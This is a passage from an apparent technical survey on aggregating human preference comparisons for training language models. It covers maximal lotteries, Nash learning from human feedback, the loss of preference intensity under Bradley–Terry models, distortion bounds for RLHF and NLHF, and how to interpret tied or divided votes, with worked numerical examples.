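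Better data can restore the guarantee in one idealised case. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. If the arrows point evenly in all directions and have equal length, and at least two annotators have different priorities, a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about answers not in the data. The guarantee can fail if the lengths vary with direction. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

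### A lottery instead of a winner

A developer can also stop looking for one best answer. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. For the loan cycle, it gives A with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9. Its win rate against each single answer, counting a match between identical answers as half a win, is:

against A: 4/9 × 0.50 + 3/9 × 0.40 + 2/9 × 0.65 = 0.5

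against B: 4/9 × 0.60 + 3/9 × 0.50 + 2/9 × 0.30 = 0.5

against C: 4/9 × 0.35 + 3/9 × 0.70 + 2/9 × 0.50 = 0.5

A rival that mixes the three answers gets an average of these results, so it can't do better than a tie either. Any single answer loses to one of the others. B loses to A by 60–40, A to C by 65–35, and C to B by 70–30. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that any finite set of answers has at least one lottery that no rival beats.

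An answer's probability doesn't measure how many people rank it first. In a three-way cycle, each answer's weight is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. B beats C by 40 percentage points, C beats A by 30 and A beats B by 20, so A, B and C get weights of 4, 3 and 2. A therefore appears 44% of the time and B 33%, even though B is the first choice of 40% of people and A of 35%.

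Conitzer and colleagues see a case for randomly giving different people different advice on controversial questions, because any one answer will leave out relevant considerations on one side, and always giving that answer may be unfair. The argument is more persuasive for a question about politics than for one about a loan, where a user who asks twice could get opposite advice.

### Training by self-play

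*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a training method, NLHF. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the preference model doesn't reduce each answer to one number, it can represent a cycle. It can start as a language model prompted to pick the better answer, and then be trained on human comparisons.

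Training is then a game between two policies that answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the predicted chance that people prefer its answer. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither can gain by changing alone. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery. In practice, both payoffs include a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, so a small λ keeps the result near the starting model.

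Nobody can solve this game exactly for all possible texts, so developers approximate the solution by self-play. The current policy generates one answer, an opponent derived from the same model generates another, and the preference model's output serves as the reward. A policy trained only to beat its latest opponent could cycle indefinitely, because the best reply to B is A, the best reply to A is C, and the best reply to C is B.

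Munos and colleagues tried two ways of steadying the process. In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, while in Nash-EMA it is a running average of the policy's past versions. They proved that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game when the policy stores a separate probability for every answer. Language models don't store probabilities this way, so the researchers used a gradient-based version for them. They compared it with RLHF on text summarisation, using another language model as the judge, which tested the quality of the summaries but not how the method handles people who disagree.

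Koriyama and Liang relate NLHF to ordinary RLHF by studying a version in which each update finds the policy that does best against the previous one, after subtracting the KL penalty. If the cyclic part of people's preferences is small, the first update nearly matches RLHF that scores each answer by its average advantage over the starting model's answers. In the loan example, this update favours B. Later updates also take the cycle into account, so A gains because it beats B, which is now more frequent. When cycles are weak, two updates capture most of the effect. Koriyama and Liang also criticise NLHF as pessimistic because it optimises against the worst possible opponent. They propose an alternative that repeatedly replaces an answer with one people tend to prefer to it.

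### What self-play leaves unsolved

A preference model avoids one weakness of the Borda rule. It compares two answers directly, so its ideal output for A and B doesn't depend on how often C appeared in the training data. Exact copies of an answer don't disturb a maximal lottery either, though Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, however close they are. Because the preference model shares its parameters across answers, the votes it predicts may differ from the votes people would cast, and the policy is an equilibrium only for the predicted votes.

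Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF also suits diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and their preferences form a cycle. The RLHF policy always gives the same answer, but a tiny change in the mix of types makes it switch to a different one. The NLHF policy gives each answer about a third of the time and barely changes.

That stability depends on the cycle. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, NLHF without a penalty always gives that answer. In the earlier example with five annotators, RLHF favoured the compromise, B, but NLHF would always give A, which two annotators ranked last.

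The lottery's result can change abruptly when a cycle breaks. Suppose C's lead over A shrinks from 65–35 to 50.1–49.9, while the other win rates stay the same. The lottery then picks A about two-thirds of the time and C about a third. If one person in 500 then switches from C to A, C's share falls to 49.9%, A becomes a majority winner, and the lottery always picks A.

NLHF still learns only which answers people prefer, not how strongly they prefer them. Under an idealised model of choice, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility among methods that see one anonymous comparison per person. But if the 25% who want to lend the whole sum believed the brother would lose his home if he were refused, while everybody else was nearly indifferent, the three win rates could be exactly the same, and C would still appear in only two answers out of nine.

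## What does a ranking leave out about how strongly people care?

Siththaranjan and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have well-off parents and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the grant may never learn how they could pay for college.

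Suppose that 80% of the customers are well off. The utilities below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Share | Value of leaving the grant out | Value of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lower-income students | 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average utility | | 0.42 | 0.52 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, leaving the grant out wins 80–20. A model that starts out giving both answers equally often would then end up leaving it out 99.9% of the time at λ = 5. But including the grant has the higher average utility, because each lower-income student gains 0.9 from it and each higher-income student loses only 0.1.

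Now suppose the lower-income students value including the grant at 0.2 instead of 1.0. The average utility of including it falls to 0.36, so leaving it out is better, yet the votes are still 80–20. A method that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this problem affects every deterministic method of learning from comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair. Their proof uses two populations that each split evenly between answers A and B. In the first population, half the people gain 3 from B relative to A and half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3. B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but its win rate is 50% in both. They also show that if people could report their utilities directly, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the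 averages. As with any pooled ratings, the reports would need a common scale.

### Do noisy choices reveal intensity?

The 80–20 vote assumes that people never pick the answer they value less. People sometimes do, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that they make this mistake more often when two answers are close in value. If so, comparisons might show how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

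If a person's utilities for two answers differ by some gap, the model puts the chance that they pick the one they value more at

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

Here β is choice sharpness, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow their own utilities. At β = 5, a higher-income student leaves the grant out 62.2% of the time, and a lower-income student includes it 98.9% of the time. If we know β and can ask one person the same question many times, we can work backwards from the share p of times they pick an answer:

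gap = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

A share of 62.2% gives a gap of 0.1, and a share of 98.9% gives a gap of 0.9. So one person's noisy choices do reveal how strongly they care, at least if each answer is independent of the last.

Training data pools choices from many people, usually with one vote from each on a given pair. At β = 5, the share of votes for leaving the grant out is 0.8 × 62.2% + 0.2 × 1.1%, or almost exactly 50%. Noise has erased the majority's lead, which is some help to the lower-income students, but the result is a tie between two answers whose average utilities differ by 0.10. With the same students and the same utilities, other values of β give other results:

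| Choice sharpness | Share of votes for leaving the grant out |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 47.8% |
| β = 5 | 50.0% |
| β = 10 | 58.5% |
| No mistakes | 80.0% |

The answer with the higher average utility wins clearly only when people choose quite unreliably. Even at β = 1, its lead is so narrow that a developer would need roughly two thousand votes on this one pair to tell it from a tie. Careful annotators make the outcome worse here, because the vote gets closer to a headcount as each person's choices follow their own utilities more faithfully.

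Knowing β doesn't solve the problem. Take β = 5 again and imagine a population that is wholly indifferent to whether the chatbot mentions the grant. Everyone picks at random, so including it has a win rate of 50%. In another population, 25% of people gain 1.0 from including the grant and 75% lose about 0.137. The first group includes it 99.3% of the time and the second 33.6% of the time, so the win rate is

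0.25 × 99.3% + 0.75 × 33.6% = 50%

The average gain in this population is 0.25 × 1.0 − 0.75 × 0.137, or about 0.15, compared with zero in the indifferent one. If we swap the gains and losses, so that 25% lose 1.0 and 75% gain 0.137, the win rate is still 50% but the average person is worse off by 0.15. A tied vote can therefore come from a population that the information helps, harms or doesn't affect. (Confusing indifference with division also causes trouble for anyone who wants a fair outcome and not just a high average.)

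### Why the curve matters

The curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability is called the link function. If it were a straight line, pooling would do no harm. Suppose each person voted to include the grant with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × gap, where the gap is positive for people who gain from the information and negative for those who lose. The pooled win rate would then be 0.5 plus half the average gap, so a developer could calculate the average gap from the votes. In the original student population, the average gap is 0.10 and the win rate would be 55%.

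The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. At β = 5, the first 0.1 of utility raises a person's chance of picking an answer by 12 percentage points, from 50% to 62%, while the step from 0.9 to 1.0 raises it by only 0.4 points. Small preferences therefore move the vote much more per unit of utility than large ones. Halpern and colleagues state that unless the link function is linear, win rates can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility, even for a single prompt with two answers. Fitting a straight line to the data wouldn't help, because the link function describes how people choose. At β = 1, the logistic curve is almost straight over gaps between −1 and 1, which is why the right answer won in that row of the table.

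Borda scores follow a similar curve when people rank many answers without making mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if a person's utilities follow a bell curve, the share of answers ranked below a given one rises steeply in the middle, where most answers lie, and flattens at the extremes, where there are few. An answer that someone finds extraordinarily valuable then gets little more credit than one they find very good.

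*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which this flattening limits a minority's influence. An option gives 70% of users a utility gain of 1 and the other 30% a loss of M. At β = 1, the 70% choose the option 73.1% of the time, so it gets at least 0.7 × 73.1% = 51.2% of all votes, however the others vote. The option already lowers average utility at M = 3, and the harm grows without limit as M rises, but the option still wins the vote.

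Aouad and colleagues also work out how the standard fit weights people when a reward model adds up known features of an answer and the differences between answers follow a bell curve. The fitted feature weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of everybody's own priorities. Each person's weight in that average is the mean, over pairs of answers, of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they pick the first answer. This product is about 0.235 for someone who splits 62:38 and 0.011 for someone who splits 99:1, so the fit discounts people whose choices are nearly certain. The paper concludes that in the limit the fit ignores those who care most, but this goes too far, because in its set-up a person's weight shrinks only about as fast as their utilities grow. Their influence therefore levels off, as it does for the 30% in the example, who still cast 30% of the votes.

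### When the majority is right

These results don't show that comparisons usually pick the wrong answer. Aouad and colleagues prove that the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility whenever opinion is symmetric around the average. Roughly, this means that for each person who values an answer more than average, another values it less by the same amount. The extremes then cancel, whatever the shape of the logistic curve. Many standard economic models of varied tastes assume this kind of symmetry.

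The usual Bradley–Terry fit can still go wrong under symmetry. The paper proposes replacing its loss with one that counts how often the order of the scores agrees with people's choices. In a simulation with "digital twins", artificial users calibrated to real people, the new method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of pairs to 8%. The simulation didn't assume symmetry, which suggests the method can help when opinion is only roughly balanced.

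The new loss wouldn't help the lower-income students. Opinion in that example isn't symmetric, because most people sit slightly to one side of the average and a few sit far to the other. The loss follows the majority on each pair, so it leaves the grant out whenever choices are sharp. One vote per person on a single pair can't show whether opinion is symmetric, because symmetric and asymmetric populations can produce the same win rate. A developer needs some other reason to assume symmetry. It seems more plausible for a choice between two writing styles than for information that a few people badly need and everyone else can skip.

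### Trade-offs across prompts

Rankings omit how strongly people care, which is a problem even when no one disagrees. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine a developer choosing between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B improves the style of its answers on two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better overall because its improvement of 100 far exceeds B's total of 0.4.

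If training could produce any model, the best one would give the best answer to every prompt. Comparisons are enough to find those answers, so the developer wouldn't need to know how strongly people care. But training can move a model only so far from its starting point, and a model's parameters affect its answers to many prompts at once, so improving one answer may mean giving up an improvement elsewhere.

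Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm cannot always select the best available model if it uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose only two models are feasible, and each gives the better answer to one of two prompts. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but each cares more about a different prompt. They would produce identical comparison data, so the algorithm would select the same model for both, and one developer would get the model that is worse given their priorities.

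In the theorem, these are two possible developers, only one of whom exists. Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to satisfy only the developer's preference, not to combine the preferences of different people. Their result is therefore separate from the one about the student population, where people disagree about a single prompt. It concerns one person whose priorities across prompts are consistent but aren't recorded in the labels. Asking the developer to compare the two whole models would reveal which is better, and that is also just a choice between two options. Whitfill and Slocum note that comparing two real chatbots this way might take someone weeks.

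To check whether training makes such trade-offs, they tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This fits their argument, though a higher loss on an example doesn't show that a person would find the model's new answer worse.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a related conclusion about tasks such as trip planning, where answers can succeed to varying degrees. Even unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training can fail to produce an approximately optimal result. They argue that this limitation mainly affects a model's ability to learn robust strategies, including reasoning habits such as backtracking. It has mattered less for instruction following and safety training, where RLHF has a better record. The amount of benefit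 that can be lost in the worst case depends on how people choose and on the training method.

### What certainty does not measure

Agreement about which answer is better can show that a difference is easy to see without showing that it is important. Whitfill and Slocum make this point in reply to an objection. Their theorem uses only which answer is better, but the Bradley–Terry model also uses how often people choose it, so the medical correction should win more decisively than the style fixes. They give two cases in which nearly everybody makes the same choice. In one, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Both win rates are near 100%, so the model assigns the two pairs about the same gap in score, although the health advice matters far more.

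This response also relies on frequencies that most datasets lack, since, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, a given pair typically has only one comparison. A reward model can use information from similar pairs, but it then estimates how often people would agree about such answers, which still doesn't distinguish a spelling mistake from a medical one. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for an improvement.

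Uncertain choices are just as hard to interpret. Only the product of β and the gap affects a person's choices, so a careful student with little at stake (β = 5, gap = 0.1) behaves exactly like a hurried student with a lot at stake (β = 0.5, gap = 1.0), and both pick the answer they value more 62% of the time. Even a complete record of one person's choices therefore gives intensity only relative to their own β, and we can't compare it with another person's unless we know both values of β.

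Some choices may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places annotators' responses on a spectrum, from stable preferences that the task measures properly to responses from people who have no underlying preference. In between are weak, context-dependent preferences that people partly form while answering. A lower-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might choose between the two answers almost at random. The developer would read this as indifference, even though information about the grant could be worth thousands of dollars to that student.

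### Letting choice sharpness vary

Standard training methods use the same choice sharpness for everybody. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, relax this assumption for DPO. The fixed factor 1/λ that scales the log-ratios in ordinary DPO's loss can also be read as choice sharpness, β. MixDPO replaces it with a distribution and predicts that people will prefer the first answer with probability

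average over β of 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in log-ratios))

Training adjusts the distribution of β together with the language model. Imai and colleagues tried log-normal and gamma distributions, which allow only positive values. They expected the method to help most where preferences vary, so they tested it on PRISM, a dataset of judgements from more than 1,500 people that includes controversial and value-laden conversations. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. For Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, ordinary DPO won 51.1% of these comparisons and the gamma version of MixDPO won 62.3%, a gain of 11.2 points. In a fuller set of runs in the paper's appendix, the same two methods won 58.7% and 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points, or about half as much.

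The results on other data were mixed. On Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, ordinary DPO won 69.3% of comparisons, the gamma version won 58.2%, and the log-normal version won 71.7%. The learned spread of β shrank quickly on this dataset and stayed wider on PRISM. Imai and colleagues take this spread as a measure of how much the strength of preference varies in a dataset. It could also reflect differences in how carefully people answered or how clear the prompts were, since all of these affect choices in similar ways.

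MixDPO may make better use of noisy comparisons, but it can't recover the missing intensities. It learns one distribution of β for the whole dataset and averages over it for every pair, so it never estimates how much a particular annotator cares about a particular answer. The average of many logistic curves is still a curved link function, so Halpern and colleagues' result applies to it too. If the students vote 80–20, MixDPO still gives the higher score to leaving the grant out.

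Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is. Because β is always positive, the model predicts that every annotator is more likely than not to pick the higher-scoring answer. It would therefore treat the lower-income students' votes for the answer that mentions the grant as mistakes, as if these students shared everyone else's preference for leaving it out.

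## How much user benefit can be lost by learning from rankings alone?

In the student example, a model that always leaves the Pell Grant out gives its users an average utility of 0.42. Always including it would give them 0.52, or 1.24 times as much. The loss can be far larger with other utilities that produce the same 80–20 vote. Suppose the higher-income students get a utility of 0.01 when the grant is left out and 0 when it is included, while the lower-income students get 0 and 1. The average utility is then 0.008 if the model always leaves the grant out and 0.2 if it always includes it, which is 25 times as much.

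To calculate a method's distortion, divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method delivers, and take the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method never loses any of the available benefit, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 to compare voting rules, assuming that voters rank the options without making mistakes.

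If utilities can take any values, the ratio can grow beyond 25 without limit. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that no deterministic rule has bounded distortion in this case, and that with many voters the best randomised rule picks an option at random. Voting theorists therefore restrict the utilities, for instance by assuming that each voter's utilities add up to one.

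Even with that restriction, the loss grows with the number of options. In an example with ten options, option W wins with just over a tenth of the first choices. Its supporters value every option at about 0.1. Everyone else values W at zero and splits their utility about equally between a personal favourite and a shared second choice, X. The average utility is about 0.01 for W and 0.5 for X, so X provides about 50 times as much utility as W. With a hundred options, the same construction gives a ratio of about 5,000.

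*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) recounts that for every deterministic rule, the worst-case factor of lost user benefit grows at least with the square of the number of options. The Borda rule does worse still, because an option that everyone ranks second can win even if it is worth nothing to anybody. Craig Boutilier and colleagues showed in 2012 that for randomised rules this factor also grows at least with the square root of the number of options.

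Guarantees that weaken as the number of possible answers grows are of little use to a language model's developer, because the model can produce a practically unlimited number of them. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* avoids this problem by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The bounds then depend on the number of features, and duplicate answers don't weaken them. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that people make mistakes when they compare answers.

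### The loss that no method can avoid

In their set-up, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Each person compares one randomly drawn pair and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own utilities, with the same choice sharpness β for everyone. The training method sees an unlimited number of these anonymous comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

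(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

once there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. In other words, the best possible guarantee is 92%, 39% or 20% of the achievable benefit.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons reveal nothing. Take β = 5 and suppose that 19.9% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80.1% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group picks A over any given rival 99.3% of the time and the second group does so 37.8% of the time, so A's win rate is

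0.199 × 99.3% + 0.801 × 37.8% = 50%

Everyone is indifferent between the other answers, so those pairs also split evenly. Every win rate in the data is therefore 50%, and no method can identify A from the win rates. If there are a hundred answers and A could be any of them, a method can't guarantee picking A more than one time in a hundred. A has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, so choosing A gives about 2.45 times the average utility the method can guarantee. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the number of answers grows and the majority's stake shrinks.

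People in the minority have ten times as much at stake as people in the majority. At β = 1, their choices are about nine times as far from an even split as the majority's. This ratio falls to four at β = 5 and only about two at β = 10, so choices reflect less of the difference in intensity as they become sharper.

Because utilities run from 0 to 1, β also determines how often someone picks an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1. Gölz and colleagues suggest that 1% is a plausible rate, which gives β ≈ 4.60 and a distortion of about 2.34. They call this quite reasonable for a worst case, but it means a model could deliver as little as 43% of the achievable benefit. If people made this mistake once in a thousand choices, the distortion would be 3.46.

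The restriction to one comparison per person matters because, with more comparisons, a method that tracked each person's choices could detect A. If each person in the example compared A with two different rivals, and chose independently each time, about 31% would pick A both times, compared with 25% if they tossed coins. RLHF and NLHF don't track who made which choice. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to them, and to any other rule that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every rival. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that with one comparison per person, the bound holds even if the developer chooses each new pair based on earlier results.

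### How win rates limit the loss

NLHF, which trains towards a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this bound exactly. The proof places the logistic curve between two straight lines. At β = 5, the curve is steepest at a utility gap of zero, where its slope is 1.25, and it rises by only 0.493 as the gap grows from 0 to 1. Over that range, the curve therefore lies below a line with slope 1.25 and above a line with slope 0.493.

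Write u(x) for the utility that a person gets from answer x. Then, for any two answers,

P(person picks x over y) − 0.5 ≤ 1.25 × u(x) − 0.493 × u(y)

The steeper line gives an upper limit of 1.25u(x) − 1.25u(y) if the person prefers x, and the shallower line gives 0.493u(x) − 0.493u(y) if the person prefers y. Replacing 1.25u(y) with 0.493u(y) in the first limit, or 0.493u(x) with 1.25u(x) in the second, can only raise it, so both limits are at most 1.25u(x) − 0.493u(y).

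Averaging both sides over the population turns the choice probability into a win rate and the utilities into average utilities. The NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So

0 ≤ 1.25 × (NLHF's average utility) − 0.493 × (best average utility)

and the best average is at most 1.25 / 0.493 = 2.53 times NLHF's. For other values of β, the slopes are β/4 and 1/(1 + exp(−β)) − 0.5, and their ratio is the formula above.

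RLHF gets a weaker guarantee. If nothing limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, strong optimisation makes it always give the answer with the highest Borda score. That answer does well on average against the answers in the data, but it may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice to connect the two, which squares the bound. They also construct populations that put a floor under RLHF's worst case. Their formulas give these values:

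| Choice sharpness | NLHF's worst case | RLHF's worst case is at least | RLHF's worst case is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| β = 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| β = 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, NLHF's worst case is about β/2, while RLHF's lies between about β and a multiple of β². DPO has the same bounds as RLHF because it produces the same policy in this idealised setting.

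The lower bound on RLHF's worst-case loss of user benefit comes from data in which almost every comparison includes the same answer, B. Answer A ties with B, and C narrowly beats B, so C gets the highest score. But A has a higher average utility than C and would also beat it in a direct vote. RLHF misses this because people rarely compare A with C.

### When the model can't move far

In practice, the KL penalty keeps the trained model near its starting point, so Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within the same KL distance. NLHF's guarantee holds for any starting model, KL distance or choice of comparison pairs, but RLHF's worst case becomes much larger and can grow exponentially with β.

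A population adapted from their proof, with β = 10, shows how this happens:

| Group | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

C is by far the best of the three answers. B beats it in only about 55 of every 100,000 comparisons, mostly because of the minority, and A beats it in about 37. Suppose C appears in the data 3,000 times as often as A or B. Almost everything the reward model learns about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, so it scores B above A, even though people prefer A to B by 73–27 in a direct vote.

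The wrong order can do harm only if the model can't switch to C. Suppose the starting model produces A and B about half the time each and almost never produces C. Under a modest KL limit, training can shift probability freely between A and B but can't make C common. RLHF therefore moves nearly all the probability to B, and the average utility is about 0.0005, 200 times lower than the 0.1 it could have been. NLHF has to do well against the other policies allowed by the limit. These rarely produce C, so NLHF follows the direct vote between A and B, which favours A.

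The example needs extreme conditions. Telling 55 wins in 100,000 from 37 would take well over 100 million comparisons on this one prompt, so no realistic dataset would reliably produce this exact error. The answers in the training data must also be very different from those the starting model writes. If the starting model had written the answers that people compared, C would hardly have appeared, and A would have scored higher. A milder mismatch is likely whenever developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model, and know only that the floor of about β still applies.

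In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more favourable to RLHF, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. They re-examine the exponential result for a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, focusing on the mismatch between the training data and the starting model's outputs. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is better read as a refinement of the first than as a rebuttal.

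### When the compared pairs are linked

The bounds for RLHF without a KL limit assume that the two answers in each pair are drawn independently. If the choice of one answer affects the choice of the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any value of β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of answers and three equally large groups of people. At β = 5, the chain begins like this:

| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Value to group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous answer |
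|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 51% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55% |

Each new answer eliminates the utility of a group that valued the previous answer most and gives each of the other two groups a smaller gain. Because the logistic curve flattens, the two small gains outweigh the large loss in the vote, and the new answer wins narrowly. Average utility falls at every step and eventually approaches zero.

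If almost all the comparisons in the data are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise from each answer to the next. RLHF then picks the last answer, which can be arbitrarily worse than the first. The first answer beats the fourth 56–44, so comparing them directly would expose the problem early, but the data contain almost no such comparisons.

Developers do link the answers in a pair, for example by keeping only the best and worst of five, but nothing suggests that they build chains like this one. Gölz and colleagues are more worried about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so the models in a pair aren't independent. Their result shows that the votes alone can't rule out a large gap in usefulness between the top model and a lower-ranked one, though it doesn't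 show that the Arena's ranking is wrong.

### Reading the numbers

All these figures are for the worst possible population, and real populations may lose much less. In the original student example, at β = 10 and with no limit on drift, both RLHF and NLHF leave the grant out and lose a factor of 1.24, although NLHF's guarantee allows 5.00. A method with a better worst case also may not do better on a given prompt. In the earlier loan example with five annotators, RLHF's compromise would give higher average utility than NLHF's choice if the two who ranked NLHF's choice last had much more at stake than the others.

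The size of the ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. If we subtract 0.1 from every utility in the student table, nobody's choices change, because they depend only on the differences between utilities. But the averages fall to 0.32 and 0.42, so the ratio rises from 1.24 to 1.31. The bounds also assume that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone has the same β.

The theory also treats each prompt separately, assuming that training can produce any distribution of answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to others. It therefore leaves out the trade-offs that Whitfill and Slocum describe. A ratio for one prompt also doesn't show how much users could gain or lose from the answer.

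The guarantees also assume unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues give bounds for finite samples, but these weaken as the rarest answer becomes rarer. Almost every answer from a language model is rare, so in practice the reward or preference model has to estimate most win rates from similar pairs. This can add errors that the bounds don't cover. It can also help, because the impossibility proof treats answers as interchangeable labels, whereas a developer who reads an answer about financial aid might guess that a few people need it badly.

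Few of the sources measure distortion directly, since that requires people's utilities as well as their choices. Brodkey and colleagues measured it using human ratings of four coffees and found that NLHF's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. They also prove that their own method, which can give different groups different answers, loses almost no benefit within a group if there are enough comparisons, nearly all the group's members have the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it.

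## What happens to divided and minority opinion?

Two answers can have the same average utility even if one suits some people much better than others. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. In the loan example, the first might be B, lending only what the user can afford to lose, and the second C, lending the whole sum. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to leave nobody badly off would choose B. B also has higher Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities. For one person from each half, B gives 2 × 2 = 4 and C gives 3 × 1 = 3.

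The vote between B and C is a tie, because half the people prefer each answer by the same amount. It is still a tie if the utilities are swapped, so that C is worth 2 to everyone and B divides people. A rule that uses only this vote must treat the two populations alike, so it can't favour the widely acceptable answer in both. The vote would also be a tie if nobody cared which answer the model gave.

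Comparisons with other answers sometimes help tell B and C apart. Suppose people also compare each with an answer worth 0 to everyone. At β = 1, the answer worth 2 to everyone wins 88% of the time and the divisive one wins 84% of the time, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap in value grows. If people never made mistakes, both would win every time, and these comparisons wouldn't tell them apart.

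In other populations, no pair of answers can reveal the division. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In one such population, half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If people in the first half pick an answer with probability p, people in the second half pick it with probability 1 − p, so every pair splits 50–50 whether the weights are enormous or zero. With one anonymous comparison per person, even an infinite number of people can't distinguish a sharply divided population from an indifferent one.

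### What can lie behind a tied vote

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a further possibility, which is that people would have declined to choose if the form had let them. They might see a tie, find the answers impossible to compare or object to the question. Here are three extreme populations that produce the same votes:

| Population | Vote | Same person repeats their choice | Declines to choose, if allowed |
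|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random from moment to moment | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50–50 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form forces a choice | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Developers can distinguish the lasting split from the other two cases by asking the same person twice, and they can identify the forced choices by letting people decline to choose. They need both methods to tell all three cases apart, and a real population can include any mix of the three.

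A clear majority can be just as ambiguous. A 60–40 vote for A might come from a population in which 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. It might also come from one in which 20% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 80% have no preference but must choose, so they choose at random.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the lasting part of a disagreement equals twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier choice. The proof assumes that only a person's stable views link their first and second answers. If annotators remember their first choice and repeat it, a preference that came from a passing mood would look like a stable view.

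Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response from the developer. Averaging more labels helps with random error, a lasting split may call for different answers for different people, and a high rate of declining suggests asking a better question. In a simulation with 512 anonymous votes per question, a rule that used only those votes chose among these three responses with accuracy close to chance. The rule chose reliably when it also had up to 64 repeated comparisons and 64 answers with an option to decline. The data came from the paper's mathematical constructions, so the simulation illustrates the theorem and doesn't show how consistently real annotators behave.

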